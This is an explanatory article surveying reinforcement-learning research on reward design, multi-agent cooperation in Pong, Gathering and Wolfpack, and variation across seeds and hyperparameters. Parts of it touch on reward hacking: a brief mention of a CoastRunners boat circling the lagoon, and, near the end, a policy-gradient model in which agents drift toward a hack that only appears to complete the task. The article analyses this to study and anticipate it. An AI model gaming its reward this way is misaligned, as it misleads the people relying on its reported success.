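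*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which eleven practitioners set all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, guided by a real person's choices between video clips. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. With six people in one group and five in the other, the size of that difference is very uncertain. The work was still slow. People adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so the researchers also developed a way to learn a reward that maximises a smooth version of the coefficient.

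The number of comparisons a designer needs depends on the task. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 rollouts correlated at 0.83 with scores based on 1,200. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, 12 rollouts would probably have been far too few. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards and used the coefficient to discard bad ones before training. They later checked how well the coefficient predicted which of two rewards would produce the better agent, as judged by another AI model. It was comfortably better than guessing only when based on about 100 or more comparisons. Their system had collected at most 40 per run, so they concluded that the filter had probably not helped much.

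The choice of rollouts matters as much as the number. One comparison would have exposed the flaw in P25's reward, because with distant food an episode of drinking earns about 60 and an episode of trips for food earns about −17. With the food 3 steps away, the trips earn about 64 and the reward looks fine. The 12 rollouts in the first user study all came from a single layout with food and water in adjacent corners, the kind of layout where P23's reward works. Similarly, a set of ordinary CoastRunners races would not have included a boat circling the lagoon.

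### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who already has a trusted reward can compare a new one with it directly, without choosing any rollouts. Distance measures for rewards first remove differences that don't affect how policies are ranked, such as a doubling of every reward. Simply subtracting one reward from the other would count these differences.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe an earlier measure, EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020. EPIC replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$, for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and arriving in $s'$, with

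$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn situations and actions. This removes any potential-based shaping. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which removes differences in scale, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones. Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, it also counts moves that are impossible in the actual environment.

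STARC, the family of measures that Skalse and colleagues propose, takes account of where actions really lead. One version picks any fixed policy, calculates the return $V(s)$ that it would get from each situation, and replaces the reward with

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ is now a situation that the action can actually lead to. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures how far apart the two rewards are. Like EPIC, this ignores shaping and scale. It also ignores how a reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate had proved that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only in these three ways.

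A small STARC distance between the true reward and the reward used in training guarantees a limit on how much true reward the agent can lose through that training, even if it stops well short of the best policy. A large distance means that some change of policy would raise one reward and greatly lower the other. Gleave and colleagues had proved a limit for EPIC that covers only best policies, and Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives no such guarantee under their broader definition of loss.

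Both measures require a reward that the designer already trusts. Hungry-Thirsty has one, but a designer who had one for driving would have much less need of a new reward. STARC also requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, so a distance calculated for one layout of food and water may not hold for another.

Two rewards can have a distance of zero and still train different agents. The reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] has distance zero from the task's own score, and it was the best of the 5,196 rewards at the lower learning rate. At the higher learning rate, [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] beat it by 38 fed steps per episode to 27, although [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] gives almost nothing for being fed and not thirsty. Multiplying every reward by ten also leaves both distances at zero, but it makes SAC agents explore less, because SAC weighs reward against entropy.

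## Pong, Gathering and Wolfpack: changing one reward number or one agent setting

When two agents learn in the same game, the best behaviour for one depends on what the other has learned, which changes throughout training. Two early studies tested how pairs of agents respond to a single change. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) changed one number in the reward for the video game *Pong*. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) changed the agents' settings in two small games, *Gathering* and *Wolfpack*. In both studies, each agent was a DQN with its own network and treated the other agent as part of the environment. The researchers counted particular actions, such as serving or attacking, so the results show how the agents behaved as well as how they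 scored.

### Lowering the reward for scoring in Pong

In *Pong*, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The player who scored must then press "fire" to put the ball back in play. Normally the scorer gets +1 and the other player gets −1. Tampuu and colleagues kept the −1 for losing the ball and lowered the scorer's reward, ρ, from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.25. At ρ = 1 the game is purely competitive. At ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so both do best by keeping it in play.

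At each value of ρ, two agents trained together for 12.5 million steps and then played ten test games, each to 21 points. The ± figures give the spread over those games.

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Steps before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
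| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

A designer could have worked out much of the last column before training. If ρ is 0 or less, the server can only lose reward by starting a new point, so its best choice is never to serve. The ball then comes back into play only when the agent presses "fire" by accident. In the test games the agents acted at random 1% of the time, and "fire" is one of four actions, so an accidental serve should take 1/(0.01 × 0.25) = 400 steps on average. Most of the measured times for ρ ≤ 0 are close to that.

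For positive ρ, the reasoning gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Two equally good players each win half the points, so a point is worth (ρ − 1)/2 to each of them on average, which is negative for every ρ below 1. An agent may still gain by serving at a good moment, such as when its opponent is badly placed. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the study, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) argue that serving should therefore take longer as ρ falls, and it did. They published this argument with the results, but it requires only the rules of the game.

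The length of the rallies was much harder to foresee. For every ρ between −1 and 0, the best outcome for both agents is to keep the ball in play forever, because neither is then penalised. Yet agents trained at −0.5 made only about six hits per point, while those trained at −0.75 made about 410. Tampuu and colleagues point out that an agent that expects the rally to end soon does better to compete for the smaller penalty. Winning a point instead of losing it is worth 1 + ρ, which is 0.5 at ρ = −0.5 and 0.25 at ρ = −0.75. The incentive to compete therefore shrinks gradually as ρ falls, and the value at which agents stop competing depends on how reliably they have learned to return the ball during training.

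Small differences in skill also produce large differences in rally length. If agents return each shot with a fixed probability $q$, a rally lasts $q/(1-q)$ hits on average. Six hits correspond to a return rate of about 86%, and 410 hits to about 99.8%. The agents achieved the long rallies by moving both paddles to the top edge of the screen and hitting the ball straight back and forth. At the edge, a random move can only take the paddle down, and the paddle corrects it on the next step. The agents didn't find this position in every rally, which explains why the spread at −0.75 is larger than the average.

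Two other irregularities in the table are hard to interpret because Tampuu and colleagues do not report repeating the training at any value of ρ. The number of hits is lowest at ρ = 0, and wall bounces, which they treat as a sign of aggressive play, peak at ρ = 0.25. The small ± figures show that one trained pair played consistently over ten games, but another pair trained with the same ρ and a different seed might have played differently.

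The 2015 experiment changed the strength of the training signal along with ρ. The sizes of the two rewards add up to 2 at ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 but only to 1 at ρ = 0, where the agents returned the ball least often. For the journal version, the researchers rescaled the rewards to be equally strong at every ρ. Wall bounces were then roughly level for ρ of 0 and above and fell as ρ dropped below 0, with no peak at 0.25. Rally length still jumped at −0.75, although in two of the ten games the agents never found the long rally. The jump is therefore better supported than the peak, but the evidence for the exact ρ at which it happens comes from only two experiments.

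The ρ at which agents start to cooperate may also depend on the algorithm. At ρ = 1 one player's gain is the other's loss, so two equally skilled players should average a return of about 0. In most situations, both DQNs estimated their return at about 0.5. Q-learning is known to overestimate returns in this way, because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that agents with more accurate estimates might start to cooperate at a higher ρ.

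### Two games about cooperation and conflict

A social dilemma is a situation where everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person is tempted not to. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does.

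Leibo and colleagues argued that this leaves out an important feature of real dilemmas. Cooperating usually takes a long series of actions, which an agent has to learn to carry out, rather than a single choice. To study this, they built two grid games with episodes of 1,000 steps.

In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and every apple reappears after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the opponent from the game for a while. The attacker gets no reward for the hits but can collect apples alone until the opponent returns. The researchers measured aggression as the number of beam shots divided by the time both agents were in play.

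In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance of the prey gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are that close. The measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so it is 1 if the wolves always hunt alone and 0 if they always hunt together.

The researchers first changed the games themselves. In *Gathering*, agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the opponent for longer. In *Wolfpack*, they hunted together more when the group reward was larger and when wolves could be farther apart and still count as together. Most people would probably have guessed these directions. The two ways the wolves learned to cooperate were less obvious. They either met first and hunted as a pair, or one found the prey and waited beside it for the other.

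Leibo and colleagues checked whether the games were dilemmas by pairing agents that had learned to be peaceful or aggressive in every combination and averaging the scores. Many versions of both games had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the two games could look the same if judged by payoffs alone.

Conflict, as measured by beam use, is not always bad for the group. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. Agents without a beam frequently used up all the apples before the episode ended, and did so more often than agents that could drive each other away with one.

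Leibo and colleagues then changed one setting of the agents at a time. The table gives the effect of raising each one.

| Setting raised | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | More firing | More hunting alone |
| Memory of past experience | Less firing | Less hunting alone |
| Network size | More firing | Less hunting alone |

The researchers raised the memory from 100,000 to 1 million steps. They call it batch size, a term that usually means something else. They suggest that more experience of the other agent helps with dodging the beam more than with aiming it, and also helps wolves learn to coordinate.

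### Why more patient agents were less cooperative

A higher γ makes an agent more patient, and in the classic theory of repeated games patience is what makes cooperation possible. Suppose that two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma above again and again, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 every time. One who defects now gets 4 once and 1 every time after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

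$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ \ge\ 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and this is true for every γ. Patience makes cooperation sustainable without making it certain.

Experiments with people fit this. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette) found that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience in games where it could not be an equilibrium. Their survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), reports that cooperation is more likely, but not guaranteed, where it can be an equilibrium.

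Simple learning agents that choose directly between cooperating and defecting also tend to cooperate more when they are patient, that is, when γ is high. In the simulations of *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), cooperation was negligible when γ was 0.7 or lower. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) and *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), in which agents build up reputations, also report more cooperation at higher γ. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves, for self-play only, that two Q-learners that start by always defecting can learn a cooperative strategy under certain conditions.

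This theory would have led a designer to wrongly expect patient agents to be more peaceful in *Gathering*. The prediction probably fails because attacking in *Gathering* takes time first and brings extra apples only later, whereas defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma brings an immediate gain and a later loss.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that each of two agents collects an apple every 10 steps when they share, and that an agent alone collects one every 5 steps. An attack takes 10 steps, in which the attacker collects nothing, and removes the opponent for 25 steps. The attacker loses 0.1 apples per step for 10 steps and then gains 0.1 per step for 25 steps, so attacking pays if

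$$\gamma^{10}(1-\gamma^{25}) \ >\ 1-\gamma^{10}$$

An attack is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.945, which includes the researchers' default of 0.99 but not 0.9. If apples reappear so fast that one agent cannot keep up with them, removing the opponent gains nothing, so an attack is not worthwhile at any γ. Likewise, when apples were very abundant in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, even the high-γ agents did not learn to attack.

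The agents also had little chance to keep each other cooperating by threatening retaliation, as players in a repeated game can. Their networks received only the current view of the grid, so an agent had no record of whether the other had attacked it earlier in the episode.

The timing argument fails for *Wolfpack*, however. Suppose that a wolf beside the prey can take a reward of 1 now or wait 10 steps for its partner and get 2. Counting only this capture, waiting is better if $2\gamma^{10} > 1$, or γ above about 0.933. Patient wolves should therefore hunt together more often, but they did so less often. Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of γ only for *Gathering*. One possibility is that γ changed how easily the agents learned, as well as what they were trying to maximise. A patient agent has to estimate rewards further ahead, which may have made joint hunting harder to learn. But nobody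 could have relied on this guess beforehand, because it would apply equally well to learning to aim the beam in *Gathering*.

### Testing the explanation for network size

Network size was the setting whose effect differed between the games. According to DeepMind's summary of *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), agents with larger networks fired more at every level of apple scarcity in *Gathering* but cooperated more in *Wolfpack*.

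Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the larger network being better able to learn the harder skill in each game. In *Gathering*, the harder skill is aggression, because it requires hitting a moving opponent with a beam, while collecting apples hardly depends on the other agent. In *Wolfpack*, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

This explanation is plausible, and it would be useful because a designer could compare the difficulty of two behaviours before training. But the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and they inferred the difficulty of each skill from the rules of the games. They did not measure it separately, for example by finding the smallest network that can learn to hit a scripted opponent. They also note that very efficient peaceful gathering needs coordination too, because otherwise both agents may go for the same apple. A designer who had thought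 of this first might have classed peaceful gathering as the harder skill and predicted the opposite result. The comparison also covers only two network sizes, so it doesn't show whether even larger networks would continue the trend.

Such a result can easily seem obvious afterwards. *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from REINS, a research project at Utrecht University, comments "I am surprised that they are surprised" and calls the difference between the games fairly obvious. But the post reverses the result, claiming that more capable agents cooperate more in *Gathering* and less in *Wolfpack*.

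The difficulty of performing some actions does not fully explain why network size matters, because size also had an effect in a game where both behaviours were equally easy to carry out. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 DQN agents on a square grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperating and defecting were single actions, so neither needed aiming or coordinated movement. When the agents explored little during training, those with larger networks cooperated more, on average over 30 seeds.

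The test is not decisive. All 900 agents shared one network, unlike the pairs in *Gathering* and *Wolfpack*, and a larger network may have handled their combined experience better. The agents could also see what their neighbours had done on the previous step. Cooperating only with neighbours who cooperate is a more complicated rule than always defecting, so a larger network might still help with the harder behaviour, even though the actions are easy. Still, the result shows that the difficulty of the movements is not enough to predict the effect of network size.

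Weng and Lee also found that a larger memory of past experience led to more cooperation when the agents explored little, which agrees with the earlier result in both games. When the agents explored a lot, neither a larger network nor a larger memory helped, and cooperation fell to similarly low levels with every setting they tried.

### Settings whose effect depends on the game

Other settings can also help cooperation in one situation and harm it in another. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, agents respond to the past choices of a group of neighbours. Raising the learning rate reduced cooperation when the groups were small and increased it when they were large. The paper's explanation is that a high learning rate makes agents both learn and forget faster. Agents with few neighbours meet each situation often enough to learn at a low rate, while those with many meet most situations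 so rarely that the benefit of learning faster outweighs the forgetting.

In *MAPPO-LCR* (2025), an entropy bonus similarly helped cooperation in some settings and slowed it in others. The agents play a public goods game in which players can contribute to a pot that is multiplied by a number $r$ and shared out. When $r$ was below 5, cooperation appeared only if the bonus was large enough, because random choices gave the agents some experience of cooperating. A large bonus slowed the spread of cooperation when $r$ was above 5, because agents kept choosing randomly when cooperating was already best.

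These findings are therefore hard to turn into rules such as "larger networks cooperate more". Repeating the original experiments would at least show how stable the results are, but nobody seems to have directly repeated the network-size comparison in *Gathering* and *Wolfpack*. Researchers have since used *Gathering* for other purposes. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) used it to test a new training method, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) to test policies written by language models.

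*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides faster versions of nine social dilemma games, so such experiments take much less computing time. The nine do not include *Gathering* or *Wolfpack*, and the newer *OpenSocialJax* (2026) extends two of the nine. The closest game to *Wolfpack* is Coop Mining, in which agents can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, or mine gold for a reward of 8 each if two to four of them work on it within three steps.

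Guo and colleagues varied the reward instead of the network. In one experiment, they gave each agent a share of the others' rewards. With a sharing ratio of 0.25, a point earned by another agent counts a quarter as much as one the agent earns itself, and with a ratio of 1 both count equally. They trained the agents with a version of PPO, and the table gives the agents' average returns in four of the games.

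| Game | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Sharing helped in all four games, as one would expect, but the amount needed differed widely. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing directly. A sharing ratio of 0.25 raised the return from 0 to 1,260. The same ratio had almost no effect in Harvest: Open, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many.

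Clean Up did best at a sharing ratio of 0.5, and full sharing cut the return by almost half. When every agent receives the same reward, each one struggles to learn which of its own actions helped, and an agent can do well without contributing. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for agents to learn which actions helped. The Clean Up figures are noisy, with a spread of 340 at a ratio of 0.5 and 410 at 0.75, so the best ratio could lie somewhere else in that range. In Gift Refinement, by contrast, where each token an agent gives to another triples, any ratio below 1 lowered the return substantially.

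## Simulated robots and Atari: the same training repeated with other seeds and settings

The *Pong* results came from one pair of agents at each reward value, so some of the irregularities may have been due to chance. Researchers can measure how much results vary by chance by repeating the same training with different random seeds. They have done this most thoroughly with simulated robots and Atari games, where training takes little enough computation to repeat hundreds of times.

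### Ten runs with identical settings

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the running figure HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves were clearly different (p = 0.0016). A researcher comparing an old method with a new one over five runs each could therefore mistake a difference caused by the seeds for an improvement.

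Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a split chosen because the groups differed sharply would exaggerate the problem. But researchers at the time often averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best of several.

Scores also depended on the implementation. With the same hyperparameters, three published implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah over five seeds each. They differed in details that papers often left out.

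The effect of network size depended on the algorithm. A larger policy network lowered PPO's score on HalfCheetah from 2,201 to −1,180 but raised the score of DDPG, an algorithm that learns Q-values, from 4,198 to 5,579. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much on average with the larger network. They suggest that enlarging PPO's network may also require adjusting the learning rate or the clipping limit.

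### A hundred runs of each task

Ten runs are too few to show how results are distributed. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated robot tasks. They also tested TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn to predict the effects of actions, on 48 of the tasks, and DQN and Rainbow on five Atari games. They scored each run by its average return over the whole of training.

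The spread is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores, divided by the range of possible scores. The table gives the average spread over tasks, as a percentage.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Median score | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Robots | 29 | 29 |
| SAC | Robots | 26 | 20 |
| TD-MPC | Robots | 40 | 12 |
| TD-MPC2 | Robots | 41 | 18 |
| DQN | Atari | 23 | 17 |
| Rainbow | Atari | 57 | 14 |

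The spread for robots leaves out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored badly even in its best runs, because runs that all fail look misleadingly consistent. For comparison, the spread was at most 5% when Tanaka and Mahmood trained image classifiers by supervised learning. A likely reason for the difference is that a reinforcement-learning agent's early behaviour affects the data it learns from later.

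Better algorithms did not always have a smaller spread. Rainbow's near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones, but its scores varied almost as much.

The averages also don't show how the scores were distributed. Only about 32% of the PPO and SAC score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. Many of the others were lopsided, and some had two peaks. In a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed, so the average score falls between the two peaks and few runs score close to it.

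A designer who runs a small pilot could therefore easily see no failures and conclude that the training is reliable. If 30% of runs fail, three trial runs will all succeed about 34% of the time (0.7³), and five about 17%. Published graphs can give the same false impression, since many show the standard error, which measures how precisely the researchers know the average. It shrinks as they add runs, even if the runs still differ just as much. On a task where a two-legged body has to stand up, for example, PPO runs scored anywhere from 200 to 900 out of 1,000.

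### Changing the settings

PPO has 24 hyperparameters by one count, not including the shape of the network. Testing every combination of five values for each would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ runs, so researchers either sample the combinations or study a few settings at a time.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots with PPO and related algorithms. They varied more than 50 choices, trained three agents with different seeds for each combination and used the median score. Unsurprisingly, the learning rate and the discount factor γ both mattered a lot, and the common values of 0.0003 and 0.99 did reasonably well on all five robots.

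The policy's behaviour before any training mattered more than expected. Making the starting weights in the last layer of the policy network 100 times smaller raised the score on Humanoid, a simulated human body, by 66%. With such small weights, the agent's first actions hardly depend on what it observes. The amount of randomness in the first actions also had a strong effect.

Other choices helped on one robot and hurt on another. Value normalisation, which rescales the returns the agent learns to estimate, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and helped slightly on two other robots, but it significantly lowered the score on the two-legged Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues were not sure why. A designer who had tested it only on the other four robots would have wrongly predicted that it would help on Walker2d.

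Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how badly settings carry over from one robot to another. They first put the scores on a common scale. On each robot $e$, the 5th percentile of all the results counts as 0 and the 95th as 1. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the average score of setting $h$ on robot $e$ on this scale, and there are $n$ robots, an algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity is

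$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\max_{h}\Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_{h}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

The first term is the average score when a designer picks the best setting for each robot separately. The second is the average score when all robots share the single setting with the highest average. Suppose setting A scores 1.0 on one robot and 0.2 on another, and setting B scores 0.7 and 0.8. Separate tuning gives (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The best single setting is B, with an average of 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.9 - 0.75 = 0.15.

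Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO and six variants of it, each with one form of normalisation added. They tried five values of each of four hyperparameters (two learning rates, the entropy bonus and a setting used in estimating returns), which makes 625 combinations. They ran every algorithm with 200 seeds for each combination on each of five robots, for a total of over 4.3 million runs.

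None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. Three of them normalised the advantages (estimates of how much better each action was than usual), and all three raised both the score and the sensitivity. In the standard version, which uses the average and standard deviation of each batch, the score rose more than the sensitivity. In the other two, which use percentiles of recent returns, the sensitivity rose more. Normalisation is supposed to make an algorithm easier to tune by removing differences of scale between tasks, so a designer would expect it to lower the sensitivity.

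The earlier sweep by Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the standard version of advantage normalisation made little difference to the score. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Adkins and colleagues left out all other normalisation, so rescaling the advantages could help more.

Adkins and colleagues also counted how many of the four settings a designer must tune separately for each robot to get 95% of the best score. The score levelled off after three settings for some variants, but kept rising with each extra setting for others, so none of the four could safely be left untuned in those variants. These figures apply only to the five robots and omit combinations of settings in which more than 10% of the runs broke down numerically.

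### Which settings matter, and whether they matter more than luck

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) covers many more tasks, but its agents learned from fixed recordings. They either imitated the recorded behaviour or used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the recorded rewards without any new interaction. The study includes 162,864 policies, trained with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, half from Atari games and half from robot and navigation tasks.

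For each algorithm and dataset, one to three settings usually correlated with the score much more strongly than the rest. On Atari, the learning rate had the strongest correlation for every algorithm tested there. On the other tasks, the most important setting differed between algorithms (γ for one, network size for another) and between datasets for the same algorithm. For ACT, which imitates recorded behaviour by predicting several actions at a time, the learning rate mattered most overall, but on some datasets the number of actions predicted at a time mattered more. A designer can therefore expect a few settings to matter, but often has to run a search to find out which.

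Results from other tasks still help in choosing settings for a new one. Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of runs on a set of tasks and used the middle value of each setting as a new default. They tested these defaults on 25 other tasks, with scores scaled so that 1 matches the behaviour in the recordings. The existing defaults scored 0.47, the new ones 0.70, and a full search on each task 0.93. The new defaults therefore gave about half the improvement of a full search, without any trials on those 25 tasks.

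They also found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. This is partly because the search included many poor settings, while the repeated runs all used one good setting. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Luck may also matter less when agents learn from recordings, since an unlucky start cannot change the data. The 92% figure should not be applied to agents that gather their own experience.

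### A model with three actions

The sweeps show how far runs diverge, but not why. In 2026 Geodesic, a group that researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), published a model that is small enough to follow by hand. An agent faces the same situation over and over and picks one of three actions, each with a fixed reward $r_i$. Every action has a number $\theta_i$, called its logit, and the policy turns the logits into probabilities:

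$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}+e^{\theta_3}}$$

The average reward is $\bar r = p_1r_1+p_2r_2+p_3r_3$. A policy-gradient method changes each logit according to how much a small increase in it would raise $\bar r$. A small increase in $\theta_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_ip_j$. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives

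$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i r_i - p_i\sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Each logit therefore changes by the step size multiplied by how often the agent picks the action and by how much better than average the action is. If two actions have the same above-average reward, the logit of the likelier one rises more because the agent picks it more often.

Suppose that the first two actions are equally good and the third earns nothing. The average reward is 0.5, and one update with a step size of 1 gives:

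| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Change in logit | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Probability after | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Both good actions become more likely, but the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{0.05}$, or about 1.58. If training continues in very small steps until the agent picks the bad action 1% of the time, the ratio reaches about 4.8. At 0.1%, it is about 12.8. Between those two points the average reward rises only from 0.99 to 0.999, so a graph of the score would hardly show that the behaviour was still changing.

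Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, were the first to prove that if two options tied for the highest reward start with unequal probabilities, the ratio between those probabilities keeps growing. They also proved that the probability of every lower-reward option tends to zero. Both results assume exact updates in infinitely small steps.

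### Early luck and slow overtaking

In practice an algorithm estimates the average effect of an update from a batch of sampled actions. In the formula, the action's share of the batch replaces $p_i$, and the average reward in the batch replaces $\bar r$. Two actions that started out equal can then become unequal by chance.

Suppose the two good actions each have a probability of 0.25, and a batch of four samples happens to contain the first good action twice, the bad action twice and the second good action not at all. The first good action's logit rises by 0.25 times the step size, and the second's stays the same. The first is now 1.28 times as likely as the second if the step size is 1, and 2.7 times as likely if it is 4. With the larger step size, the first will probably also turn up more often in the next batch and become even more likely.

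Larger batches reduce this effect. The typical difference between the two actions' shares is about 0.35 in a batch of four and 0.035 in a batch of 400. Smaller steps also help, because random differences between batches partly cancel out before any one batch has changed the policy much. In Geodesic's simulations from a tied start, the final policies spread out much more between the two good actions when batches were small and steps were large.

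An action with a lower reward can also remain more likely than one with a higher reward for a long time. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time, and a hack that only appears to complete it always gets the reward. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.2 for an honest attempt, 0.02 for the hack and 0.78 for an action that earns nothing. The average reward is 0.18. The honest attempt's logit changes by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.18) = 0.124, and the hack's by 0.02 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.016, each multiplied by the step size. The honest attempt's logit grows faster because the agent tries it ten times as often.

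This reverses once the agent almost always makes honest attempts. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so honest attempts are no better than average, but the hack is still better. With a step size of 1 and no failing action left, the hack takes about 270 updates to reach a probability of 50% if it starts at 1%, and about 2,500 if it starts at 0.1%. Someone who stopped training after 200 updates would see an honest agent in both cases and have little reason to expect more of the same training to change it.

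These results depend on the learning rule. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares the rule above with natural policy gradient, which it describes as the prototype for TRPO and PPO. In its exact form, natural policy gradient raises each logit by the step size times the reward, without the factor $p_i$. The logits of two equally good actions therefore rise by the same amount, and the ratio of the actions' probabilities stays at 1.5.

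With sampled actions, natural policy gradient depends more on luck. The version that Mei and colleagues studied divides the reward of a sampled action by its probability, so an unlikely action gets a very large boost when it is sampled. The agent then tries that action more often, which boosts it further. They proved that, if all rewards are positive, this method can settle permanently on any action, even the worst. Under the same conditions, the rule in Geodesic's model approaches the best action, though more slowly. They also proved that a method that learns only from its own samples can't both eliminate this risk and converge faster than the plain rule. PPO limits the size of its updates, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

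### What the model leaves out

The model has one situation, three actions and one task. A robot chooses from a continuous range of movements many times a second, and each choice affects the situations that follow. The robot's policy is also a neural network, so an update for one situation changes the behaviour in others. The model gives each action a separate logit, and Geodesic says other ways of representing the policy might behave differently. DQN doesn't learn by policy gradients, so the model cannot explain the spread between DQN's Atari runs.

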